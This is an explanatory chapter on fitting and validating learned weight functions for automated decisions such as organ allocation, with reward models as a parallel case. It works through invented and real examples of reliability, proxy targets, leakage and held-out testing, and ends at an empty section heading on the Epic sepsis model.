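# Validating Learned Weight Functions in High-Stakes Automated Decisions

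## What a learned weight function is and how it decides cases

A learned weight function is a rule, fitted to data, that sets how much each consideration counts when an automated system ranks or accepts cases. Such functions are useful where someone must repeatedly weigh unlike things against one another. The United States ranks candidates for a donor lung by a weighted sum of their attributes (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*). The United Kingdom offers donor livers by a score of expected benefit. Developers train language models against reward models, which are trained on judgements of quality to score another model's outputs.

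A committee can also choose weights by hand. In kidney exchanges, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, committees often do this in an ad hoc and opaque way, according to *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020). Learned weights instead come from records of who lived and who died, which of two patients people chose, or what surgeons did.

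A *criterion* is one consideration that counts in a decision, such as urgency or waiting time, expressed as a number. The *weight function* gives each criterion its weight. The *decision score* is the weighted sum of the criteria:

S(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · vᵢ(x)

Here x is the case, vᵢ(x) is its value on criterion i, and wᵢ(x) is the weight of that criterion. The system computes S for every case and either ranks the cases by S or accepts those above a cut-off.

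### An invented example

Suppose a hospital has one organ and two patients, P and Q. It rates each patient on urgency, expected benefit and waiting time, all scaled from 0 to 1, with higher numbers giving a stronger claim. Its learned weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in that order. A second fit to slightly different data gives 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18.

| Patient | Urgency | Benefit | Waiting time | Score with 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Score with 0.55, 0.27, 0.18 |
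|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.593 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.572 |

Under the first weights, P scores 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.57 and Q scores 0.25 + 0.27 + 0.06 = 0.58, so Q receives the organ. Under the second weights, each of which is within 0.05 of its first value, P receives it.

The reversal comes from a change in the *trade-off rate*, the amount of one criterion that makes up for losing one unit of another. For a weighted sum, this rate equals the ratio of the two criteria's weights. Under the first set, one unit of urgency is worth 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67 units of benefit, so a patient whose urgency falls by 0.1 needs about 0.17 more benefit to keep the same score. Under the second set, the rate is 0.55/0.27 ≈ 2.04. The rate between waiting time and benefit is two thirds in both sets, so the sets differ only in how heavily they weight urgency relative to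 the other two criteria.

P leads by 0.3 in urgency. Q leads by 0.4 in benefit and by 0.2 in waiting time, which is equivalent to another 0.133 of benefit, so Q's total lead is 0.533 units of benefit. P therefore wins if a unit of urgency is worth more than 0.533/0.3 ≈ 1.78 units of benefit. Of the two fitted rates, 1.67 favors Q and 2.04 favors P, so we can't determine from the data who should have the organ unless we can distinguish between these rates.

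### Why only ratios can be tested

If the hospital multiplied all its weights by ten, P would score 5.7 and Q 5.8, and Q would still come first. Any positive constant would leave the result unchanged, as long as it is the same for every case and any cut-off is multiplied by it too. Observed rankings therefore show only the ratios between weights, which are the trade-off rates, and not their absolute size. For this reason, Zilberstein and colleagues scale their weights to sum to 1.

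The ratio of two weights can be interpreted only if the scales of their criteria are known. If a hospital redefines a waiting-time value of 1 from ten years to five, it must halve the weight to keep the ranking the same. In the heart-transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues, life years gained per donor heart had an average weight of 0.37 and one-year survival on the waiting list had 0.28. The ratio of these weights gives the relative importance of moving across each objective's full 0-to-1 scale, not of a life year against a percentage point of survival.

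### Fixed weights and weights that depend on the case

In the invented example the weights are the same for everyone, and wᵢ(x) is simply wᵢ. The original MELD score (Model for End-stage Liver Disease), which rates the severity of liver disease from blood tests, also has fixed weights. *Comparison of Postoperative MELD-Based Scores in Predicting Mortality After Liver Transplantation* gives its formula, in which ln is the natural logarithm and INR a measure of slow clotting:

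MELD = 9.57 · ln(creatinine) + 3.78 · ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 · ln(INR) + 6.43

MELD 3.0, the version used in the US since July 2023, has weights that depend on the case. One of its criteria is how far the patient's blood sodium is below 137 millimoles per litre, and the weight on that shortfall is 0.82 − 0.24 · ln(bilirubin). When bilirubin is 1 milligram per decilitre, each millimole per litre of shortfall adds 0.82 points to the score. At 10 milligrams per decilitre it adds 0.27, and at about 30 it adds almost nothing. Above that the weight is negative, so a lower sodium reading slightly reduces the score.

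Fixed weights of zero or more can never produce such a reversal, but case-dependent weights can, so a tester has to check for it. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) lists minimal conditions for any function that combines morally relevant values into one. The reversal violates the condition called Pareto, which says that if a case improves on one value and stays the same on the rest, its total must not fall.

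Some reward models have the same structure. *reward-lens* (2026) describes ArmoRM, which computes 19 quality scores for an answer, while a separate network takes the user's prompt and outputs 19 weights that sum to one. A legal-text reward model in *Mecellem Models* (2026) does this with five scores. Such a model can have a different trade-off rate between, say, accuracy and courtesy for each prompt, and *reward-lens* warns that using a single direction to represent all of these rates would be misleading.

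### Four ways to learn the weights

*Regression on outcomes* needs records of what happened to past cases. For a numerical outcome y, such as years survived, the analyst chooses the weights that minimise the squared prediction error over all past cases j:

Σⱼ (yⱼ − Σᵢ wᵢ · vᵢ(xⱼ))²

Statisticians model deaths over time with survival regression, which works on the same principle and produced the MELD coefficients. A weight learned this way measures predictive value. Creatinine has a coefficient of 9.57 in MELD because it helps to predict death, not because someone judged how much a failing kidney ought to count. The method learns only from outcomes, so death records can show how urgent P's case is, but not how much a long wait should count in Q's favour.

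*A logit model of paired choices*, also known as the Bradley-Terry model, starts from judgements. People see two cases, A and B, and pick one. The model gives the probability of their choice as

Pr(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S(A) − S(B)))

and the analyst chooses the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

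Freedman and colleagues applied this model to kidney patients. They built eight fictional patients from three two-valued attributes (age 30 or 70, rare or heavy drinking, healthy or with skin cancer in remission) and asked 289 people to choose between the patients in each of the 28 possible pairs. They explain the fitting with a smaller example, in which 100 people prefer patient a to b 63 times, a to c 72 times and b to c 58 times. They write the model as p_a/(p_a + p_b), the formula above with p = e^S. With p_a set to 1.00, they get 0.57 for p_b and 0.40 for p_c, which predict frequencies of 0.64, 0.71 and 0.59. These are close to the observed frequencies but not exact, because two free numbers have to account for all three.

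The logit model's choice probabilities, unlike the ranking, depend on the overall size of the weights. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the gap of 0.01 between Q and P implies that people would choose Q 50.25 percent of the time; with weights ten times larger, the figure is 52.5 percent. The fitted size describes how consistently people choose and does not affect who ranks first. Sometimes even the ratios between weights matter little. Freedman and colleagues used their scores only to break ties between matchings with the same number of transplants, and when they replaced the scores in simulation with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, almost the same patients received kidneys. Many different weightings produce the same order of their eight patient types, but when criteria are finely graded, as for P and Q, a small shift in the weights can change the order.

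Fitting one set of weights to everybody's answers also assumes that people broadly agree, but *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) objects that the answers in the kidney survey varied greatly. Zilberstein and colleagues used a different algorithm for paired comparisons to fit weights separately to each of their 26 participants, then averaged them. The mean weight was 0.37 for life years (standard deviation 0.17) and 0.28 for survival on the waiting list (standard deviation 0.20), so the averages may describe few of the participants.

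*Inference from demonstrated behaviour*, or inverse reinforcement learning, dispenses with surveys. The analyst takes a record of real decisions, each with the options then available, and looks for weights under which those decisions make sense. The usual model gives the probability of choosing option a as

Pr(a) = e^(αS(a)) / Σ_b e^(αS(b))

where the sum runs over all available options b, and α measures how strictly the choices follow the score. With two options and α = 1 this is the logit formula again.

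Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, applied a version of the method that lets the weights drift over time to US liver transplants from 1995 to 2020. The options were the patients on the waiting list when each organ arrived, described by eight features. They measured each feature's relative importance as its absolute weight divided by the sum of all eight absolute weights. INR and creatinine were among the least important features in 2000 and became markedly more important over the following decade. MELD, which weights both heavily, had come into use in 2002, but the algorithm was not given this information. The result is good evidence that the method can detect a known change in practice, but weaker evidence for the exact size of any weight, since nobody knows the true weights behind the historical decisions.

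The method has two difficulties. First, it requires a complete list of the options that were open at the time, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Second, behaviour seldom determines a single set of weights. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) restate in *Value Alignment Verification* the basic result that infinitely many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. These include the function with all weights at zero, under which every choice is equally good.

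*A neural reward model* learns from paired choices too, usually between two answers to one prompt, but nobody supplies the criteria. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, developers typically take a trained language model, remove the part that predicts the next word, and add a layer that turns the network's last internal state into a single number r. Training then minimises the average of

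−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the function in the logit model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly calls the procedure logistic regression on reward differences. Adding a constant to every reward leaves these differences, and so the predictions, unchanged.

The added layer is also a weighted sum, but its inputs are unnamed internal numbers, possibly thousands of them. None of these has to correspond to accuracy or courtesy, so a developer cannot read the trade-off between the two from the weights, as the hospital can for urgency and benefit. The developer has to infer it from the scores the model gives to selected answers.

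### Reliability and validity

A weight function is *reliable* if it treats like cases alike and if refitting it to fresh data of the same kind gives nearly the same decisions. It is *valid* if it gives the right factors the right relative weights.

Reliability is a matter of degree. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), linear models refitted to the same person's choices agreed on about 85 percent of pairs on average, compared with 90 percent for a simulated judge with perfectly consistent answers. Low agreement also undermines validity, because if one fit gives the organ to Q and the next gives it to P, at least one of them is wrong about this pair.

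High reliability, however, does not establish validity. A fitting procedure consistently reproduces the patterns in its data, including mistaken ones. MELD-Na, the predecessor of MELD 3.0, always gave a man and a woman with identical blood values the same score. But women have poorer kidney function than men at the same creatinine level, so the score understated women's risk of death by up to 2.4 points, according to *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*. Refitting the formula to more patients could not have removed the error, because it had no term for sex. MELD 3.0 adds 1.33 points for women, among other changes.

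Reward models can fail in the same way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that accuracy should far outweigh politeness on a factual question, since politeness doesn't make a wrong answer any better. A model that rewarded politeness equally on every prompt would be consistent but would still score answers to factual questions wrongly.

To find a failure of this kind, a tester needs a standard outside the fitted function, and the natural choice differs among the four methods. Weights learned by regression can be compared with later outcomes, those learned from paired choices with people's considered judgements, and those learned from demonstrated behaviour with expert practice. These standards can conflict. For example, surgeons may habitually favour patients whom the public would rank lower. Baum and Slavkovik argue that choosing a procedure for combining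 values or preferences is itself a moral decision. Someone therefore has to decide whose view of urgency and benefit the hospital's weights should match before anyone can test whether 1.67 is the right rate.

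## Checking the judgements and outcomes the weights are learned from

If the hospital wants its weights to match a panel's considered judgements, it needs to check whether the panel's answers are consistent enough to learn from. If it uses later outcomes as its standard instead, it needs to check whether the recorded outcome is the one it cares about. Both checks should come before any fitting, because a model that learns a mistake from the training data will pass the test if the test data contain the same mistake.

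### Do people give the same answer twice?

Most surveys ask each person each question only once, so nobody can tell a firm view from a passing one. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* describes two studies that repeated some questions. The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and participants could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks. The patients in the first study differed in life gained from the transplant, child dependants, drinking and past crimes. Those in the second differed in years of life gained, elderly dependants, waiting time, working hours after the transplant and obesity. The researchers repeated six pairs in every session, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of the attributes so that participants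 would be less likely to recognise them.

Many people dropped out. The researchers analysed only the 19 and 52 participants who had answered at least 300 of the 600 questions, and discarded every session with a failed attention check. Their results therefore describe fairly persistent and attentive people, and an ordinary survey sample could well answer less consistently.

They defined *stability* as the share of times a person gave their most frequent answer, so someone who picks the same patient in eight sessions out of ten is 80 percent stable. On the six pairs designed to be uncontroversial, three in each study, average stability was 99 percent or higher. On controversial pairs, according to their summary, people changed their answers about 10 to 18 percent of the time. The figures for individual pairs are slightly lower. On the four pairs that divided participants, with fewer than 75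 percent of answers favouring the same patient, people departed from their usual answer 10.3 to 14.2 percent of the time. Individuals ranged from 50 to 100 percent stable on such pairs, and only 5 of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer on any of the six.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this instability. In the second study, a pop-up window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2 percent of trials. They also spent longer on their unusual answers than on their usual ones (for one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1). The best predictor of instability was how close the two patients' scores were under a logit model fitted to each participant's choices. Stability on the controversial pairs rose with the gap between the scores (rank correlation 0.54).

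This makes a trade-off rate hard to estimate. If one patient leads on every criterion, that patient wins under any positive weights, so the panel's answer gives no information about the weights. Only pairs like P and Q, where each patient leads on at least one criterion, can be used to estimate the rate. The closest of these pairs are the most informative, but the panel's judgements on them are also the least stable.

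*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a larger study, which followed 404 people through three to five sessions of comparing patients described by eight attributes. On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated pair 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models trained on the least stable participants had error rates 5 to 16 percent higher than models of stable ones. Some participants relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on, while others' answers varied without any pattern. An analyst can average out patternless variation by asking again, but if a person's view has changed, averaging the old and new views gives weights that the person may never have held.

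Judgements of chatbot answers may be even less steady. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer as before in 68.0 percent of cases. The figure was 73.9 percent where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6 percent where they had called it slightly better, so the researchers tested their models only on the first group. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a person in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, who rated the same neutral reply to a question about a celebrity 87 and then 54. The researchers were looking for inconsistent ratings, so this example doesn't show how common such changes are.

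### The limit on accuracy

Unsteady answers limit how accurate any model can appear. Suppose a person has a settled answer to a question and gives it with probability q, independently each time, where q is at least one half. A perfect model of her settled view matches a fresh answer with probability q. Two of her own answers match if both are the settled one or both are the other one:

Pr(two sittings agree) = q² + (1 − q)²

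For q = 0.86, the perfect model matches 86 percent of her answers, while her own answers from two sittings agree only 0.740 + 0.020 ≈ 76 percent of the time. A developer who took her self-agreement as the best achievable accuracy would therefore set the target ten points too low. A target of 95 percent would be unreachable.

The formula also works backwards. If two sittings agree with frequency a, then

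q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For the chatbot judgements, a = 0.68 gives q = 0.80, so even a perfect reward model would match only about 80 percent of single answers like these. This estimate is rough, partly because it rests on 75 comparisons. The 95 percent interval for a is about 0.57 to 0.79, which puts q between 0.69 and 0.88. The formula also allows for only two answers, but participants could choose a third, "about the same".

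Knowing q makes an accuracy below the limit easier to interpret. If a model gets the settled answer right with probability p, and its mistakes are unrelated to her lapses, it matches a fresh answer with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A measured accuracy of 80 percent with q = 0.86 then implies p ≈ 0.92, so most of the apparent errors come from her answers rather than the weights.

The value 0.86 is close to the average stability on the controversial pairs of the second kidney study (85.8 to 87.9 percent), but stability only approximates q. It can't fall below 50 percent, and chance pushes it up when there are few repeats. Someone who tossed a coin every time would have q = 0.5, but over ten sittings her more frequent answer would turn up 6.2 times on average, for a stability of 62 percent. Stability also approximates q only if people's views don't change. A person who firmly chose A throughout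 the first week and B throughout the second would score 50 percent, less than the coin-tosser.

Averaging over people also causes a problem because their stability varies. On those pairs, its standard deviation across participants was about 14 points. If q varied that much around a mean of 0.86, two sittings would agree about 80 percent of the time instead of 76. For the same reason, a q calculated from pooled agreement is too high whenever stability varies between people or questions, so the 80 percent estimate for chatbot judgements is more likely too high than too low.

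The limit also depends on which questions the test contains. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, trained classifiers on answers from a kidney survey of the same design and reached accuracies of roughly 86 to 92 percent. These accuracies can exceed the 86 percent limit on controversial pairs because most of the survey's pairs had randomly chosen attributes and many were easy. The team must therefore measure q on the same mix of pairs it will use to test the model, and should report close pairs separately.

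### Do the weights themselves move?

In the two kidney studies, linear models refitted to one person's choices agreed with each other less often than models of a perfectly consistent simulated judge. The researchers repeated the comparison with random forests, which combine many decision trees and can therefore represent thresholds. They fitted one forest to each session and compared the forests' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions by the same person agreed on 81 percent of pairs in the first study and 80 percent in the second. Models of two different people agreed on 75 and 73 percent, only about six or seven points less.

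Some of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers. Random forests fitted to the simulated judge's sessions agreed on 88 to 89 percent of pairs, so this accounts for 11 to 12 percentage points. The researchers took the remaining seven to nine points of disagreement as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. If a person had constant weights but sometimes gave the wrong answer, the models fitted to their answers would also disagree more than the simulated judge's models. A fairer baseline would generate answers from fixed weights, flip some of them at the rate seen in the repeated pairs, and refit the models. If agreement then fell to 80 percent, noise would be enough to explain the result, and collecting more answers per person would help. If agreement stayed well above 80 percent,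 the person's weights had probably changed.

### Asking people for their weights

People may be unable to state their weights when asked directly. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a kidney. After working through three pairs of patients, participants rated how well five descriptions fitted their own way of deciding: following their gut, choosing the least regrettable option, choosing the most satisfying one, applying if-then rules, or assigning weights and adding them up. Most favoured assigning weights, but when the interviewers asked what the weights were, participants could only say that one attribute counted more than another.

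Ranking the factors by importance isn't enough to decide between P and Q. Both sets of weights in the invented example put urgency first, benefit second and waiting time third, but they give the organ to different patients.

The interviews also suggest that many people don't give each attribute a single fixed weight. Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or similar transformations. One considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Others counted waiting time only once it approached five years, after the interviewers told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise alike. While explaining their reasons, four interviewees changed their minds about whether an attribute mattered at all.

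A weighted sum distorts such views even if people hold them consistently. Suppose someone gives no points for no children, one point for one child and one point for two. A straight line fitted to these three values gives half a point per child, which is too little for the first child and too much for the second. Collecting more answers won't correct this, but changing the criterion to "has dependants" will, so it is worth interviewing a few people before choosing the criteria. However, twenty interviews can't show how common each rule is, and the researchers note that participants often confused how they decided with the policy they would recommend.

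### Two sets of weights for the same lungs

To prepare a new points score for donor lungs, the US transplant network obtained one set of weights by inferring them from past rankings and another by surveying the transplant community on what the weights should be.

Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, analysed the 6,466 ranked lists that the allocation system produced for adult donors in 2018, with about 400 candidates on each. They used a *rank-ordered logit*, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the first candidate from the whole list, the second from those who remain, and so on. If S₍ₖ₎ is the score of the candidate in place k, the probability of the ranking is the product over all places of

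e^S₍ₖ₎ / Σ_{j ≥ k} e^S₍ⱼ₎

The score had four criteria. Each point on the Lung Allocation Score, a 0-to-100 measure of medical priority, added 0.040, and each nautical mile from the donor's hospital subtracted 0.007. A blood type identical to the donor's added 1.008, a compatible but not identical one subtracted 1.008, and being under 12 subtracted 1.601. An extra 25 points of medical priority therefore added 1.0, enough to offset about 143 nautical miles.

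*Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports the survey, in which 196 people, chiefly transplant professionals and patients, compared six attributes two at a time. They rated how much more important one was than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely). This method, the *Analytic Hierarchy Process*, turns the ratings into weights that sum to 100 percent. The average participant took eight minutes. The network's lung committee also did the exercise.

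| Criterion | Past rankings | Community | Lung committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency on the waiting list | 7% | 18% | 27% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 10% |
| Age | 4% (adults first) | 22% (children first) | 26% (children first) |
| Distance or ease of placement | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Biological matching | 5% | 18% | 10% |
| Earlier living donation | not used | 11% | 9% |

The most striking difference is in distance, but much of it comes from the scale. Stewart and colleagues computed each criterion's importance by multiplying its coefficient by its full range. Because the farthest candidate in the data was 4,415 nautical miles away, distance got 30.9 points, against 3.8 for medical priority. Lungs rarely travel that far. If the range were 1,000 miles, distance would get 7.0 points and its share would fall to 48 percent, even though the coefficients and rankings stayed the same.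 Distance would still come first, so the two methods do disagree, but by much less than 81 to 10.

The community's weights have the opposite defect, because respondents compared the importance of urgency and placement efficiency only in general terms, while the committee worked separately on how to convert each attribute into points. Respondents weren't asked how many miles they would accept for a given rise in urgency, so that trade-off is unknown. The fairly even weights may also hide strong disagreement. Both patients and hospital professionals gave some extreme ratings in each direction when comparing urgency with survival, and these partly cancelled out in the averages.

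Other rows also compare different things. "Biological matching" meant only blood type in the analysis of past rankings, but included antibodies and height in the survey. The age weights point in opposite directions because the old policy put adults ahead of young children for adult lungs. The committee's column adds to only 91 percent. Alcorn elsewhere gives the committee's balance as 54 percent equity to 46 percent utility, which would fit if biological matching were 19 percent instead of 10.

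A computer produced the rankings by fixed rules, so they were perfectly repeatable, but the fitted score still didn't reproduce them exactly. Its average Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) was 0.80, so it reversed about one pair in ten. The old rules sorted candidates into distance zones and ranked everyone in a nearer zone ahead of everyone in a farther one, ignoring distance within each zone. A score that falls by a constant amount per mile can't reproduce that. Stewart and colleagues give the example of a candidate with a priority score of 50 at 200 miles and another with a score of 90 at 251 miles. The old rules put the first ahead because a zone ended at 250 miles, while the fitted score puts the second ahead, by 2.85 to 1.61.

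Such reversals may improve on the old policy, and one purpose of the new score was to remove the hard boundaries. But they also mean that nobody deliberately settled on 143 miles per 25 points. The authors acknowledge that their weights may not reflect what policymakers intended. One exercise examined what the system did and the other what people thought it should do, so a gap between them should be discussed but isn't evidence that either is wrong.

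### The consistency ratio

A person's ratings of importance can also contradict one another within a single sitting. If urgency is twice as important as benefit, and benefit twice as important as waiting time, then urgency should be four times as important as waiting time. Thomas Saaty, who devised the Analytic Hierarchy Process, proposed a *consistency ratio* to measure how far the ratings depart from this rule.

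The analyst puts the ratings in a square table, with a_ij the importance of criterion i relative to criterion j and a_ji = 1/a_ij. The weights are the table's principal eigenvector, the set of numbers that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table, and λ is the factor by which it grows. With n criteria, λ equals n if the ratings are perfectly consistent and exceeds n otherwise. The consistency ratio is

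CR = [(λ − n) / (n − 1)] / RI

where RI is the average value of the bracketed term for tables filled in at random, 0.58 for three criteria in Saaty's original figures. By convention, analysts accept a ratio of up to 0.10.

The calculation is simpler for three criteria. In that case λ = 1 + t + 1/t, where t is the cube root of a₁₂ · a₂₃ / a₁₃, and each criterion's weight is proportional to the cube root of the product of the entries in its row. Suppose a panel member rates urgency at 2 against benefit, and benefit at 2 against waiting time. The table shows the results for four possible ratings of urgency against waiting time.

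| Third answer | Weights (urgency, benefit, waiting) | λ | CR | Who gets the organ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.571, 0.286, 0.143 | 3.000 | 0 | P |
| 3 | 0.540, 0.297, 0.163 | 3.009 | 0.008 | P |
| 2 | 0.493, 0.311, 0.196 | 3.054 | 0.046 | Q |
| 1 | 0.413, 0.328, 0.260 | 3.217 | 0.187 | Q |

The ratio flags the last answer, which makes urgency equal to waiting time after she has placed it two steps above. But both 3 and 2 pass, and they give the organ to different patients. A low ratio therefore shows that the ratings are coherent, but not that they are precise enough to decide a close case or that she would give them again next week. The analyst should calculate the ratio for each respondent before averaging, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out and make an incoherent group look consistent.

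### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Weights learned from outcomes avoid the problem of wavering judges, since a death is a death whoever records it. They have three other weaknesses.

The first is a *proxy target*, a quantity that the analyst predicts instead of the one that matters, because it is in the records. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes what became the standard case. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to pick out the patients with the greatest health needs for extra care, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of care. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had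 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so testing it against cost would not have revealed the fault. The researchers found it by comparing the number of chronic illnesses, a second measure of need, between groups of patients with the same score. Anyone who suspects a proxy is flawed can make the same check, provided that the second measure isn't biased by the same factors. Recorded diagnoses, for instance, depend partly on who gets to see a doctor, as cost does.

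*Short follow-up* is a milder form of the same problem. The old Lung Allocation Score counted survival only in the first year after a transplant, so a patient likely to live for three more years and one likely to live for fifteen could both get nearly full marks. Several respondents to the lung survey objected, and one wrote that "no one undergoes lung transplant for 1-year benefit". A longer horizon, such as the five years in the UK liver score, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. It also relies on older data, because analysts can observe ten-year survival only in people treated at least ten years ago, when surgery and drugs were different. Before choosing a horizon, analysts should refit the weights with a shorter and a longer one, if they have the data, and check which patients' rankings change.

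The third weakness is *treatment that hides risk*. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the models learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real. Hospitals considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be in such danger that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients.

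Suppose pneumonia kills 20 percent of asthmatics without intensive care, 8 percent with it, and 11 percent of all other patients. If hospitals put every asthmatic in intensive care, asthmatics in their records die less often than other patients, and a regression on deaths gives asthma a protective weight. A hospital that then used the score to send asthmatics home would expose them to the 20 percent risk, which appears nowhere in the data. More records from the same hospitals would only make the wrong weight more precise, and the weight would also pass a test on held-out patients who had received the same care.

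The developers found the fault because one of their models was a list of readable rules. They judged the neural network, their most accurate model, too risky to use because it might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody had noticed. Doctors can look for such patterns before any fitting by going through the criteria and asking what each one prompts a hospital to do. If some patients who met a criterion went untreated, the analyst can compare them with treated patients of similar severity. If all of them were treated, the analyst has to estimate the untreated risk from another source, such as data from an earlier period or medical knowledge.

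In organ allocation, analysts use waiting-list records to estimate how long patients survive without a transplant. But the sickest patients tend to get organs first, so how long they would have survived without one is never observed. An analyst who treats their leaving the list as unrelated to their health will underestimate their risk of dying without a transplant, and therefore the weight that urgency should have.

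### Checklist

A team should complete the rows that apply to its data before it fits the final weights.

| Source of the weights | Repeat | Measure | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired choices | Put a random sample of pairs, and some close ones, to the same people days later, with positions swapped | Agreement between sittings, q with its margin of error, and agreement between models refitted to each session | The wording, dates, every answer, and who was excluded and why |
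| Ratings of importance | Ask again on another day, with the range of each criterion stated | Each person's consistency ratio, and the spread of weights between people and groups | The scale of each criterion and how the team averaged the ratings |
| Past decisions | Refit with thresholds or zones in place of straight lines | The share of past rankings that the fitted score reverses | The rules in force at the time and the options then available |
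| Outcomes | Refit with a second target and with a different follow-up period | The second target among cases with equal scores, group by group | What the target stands in for, who left the data early, and the treatment that each criterion triggers |

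## Validating on held-out cases and refitting the weights

Once the judgements or outcomes have passed these checks, the team can fit the weights. It then tests them on *held-out data*, cases it uses only for testing and not for fitting or model selection. What the team can learn from the test depends on how the held-out cases differ from the training cases.

### Choosing the split

| Split | Held-out cases | What a drop in accuracy can reveal | What stays hidden |
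|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random share of all cases | The function has fitted chance patterns in the training cases | Any fault that all the cases share |
| By person or site | Every case from some people or hospitals | The weights suit only the people or hospitals that supplied the data | Changes over time |
| By time | The most recent cases | Patients, treatments or record-keeping have changed | Conditions at other hospitals |
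| Separate source | Cases that another organisation collected | The function depends on local conditions or habits | Which of the many differences caused the drop |

*External validation* means testing on cases from a place, period or population that supplied no training data, for example by holding out whole hospitals, later periods or a separate source.

A random split is the easiest to make and to pass. If an analyst randomly split the answers from the kidney surveys that repeated questions, one person's answers to the same pair would appear in both the training and test sets, and a flexible model could score well by memorising them. That score would be little evidence of how well the model predicts the answers of people who weren't surveyed. A hospital that wants a panel's weights to represent public opinion should therefore hold out all the answers from some people. A hospital that learns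 its weights from outcomes should hold out all the records from some hospitals, if it has data from enough of them.

### Leakage and repeated testing

*Leakage* occurs when training or testing uses information that won't be available for real decisions. It can happen when the same people appear in both the training and test cases, or when a team prepares its data. For example, a team that picks its criteria by their correlation with the outcome in the full dataset has already used the test cases. It should choose criteria, fill in missing values and set the 0-to-1 scales using only the training cases, then apply the same steps to the test cases.

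Leakage can also come from a criterion that records an earlier human decision. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, but doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could be credited with warning of a problem that a doctor already suspected. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the likely reasons for the model's poor results elsewhere.

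Testing many versions on the same cases and picking the best inflates its measured accuracy, even without a leak. Suppose the hospital tests 20 weight functions, each with a true accuracy of 80 percent, on the same 500 pairs. Each result has a standard error of √(0.8 · 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 83.3 percent on average, which is 1.87 standard errors too high. Real versions resemble one another, which reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. The team should therefore choose between versions on a separate set of *validation cases* and run only the winner on the test set.

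The test set should stay with someone who neither builds the model nor gains from its approval, such as the transplant registry or a statistician who answers to the hospital's board, and the developers should have no access to it. Before the test, the developers and the holder write down the measures and the pass mark. The developers then hand over a frozen model. The holder runs it, logs the run and returns only overall results, because case-by-case results would let the developers tune the model to those cases. If they change the model in response to a result, the next test needs fresh cases.

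### The Epic sepsis model

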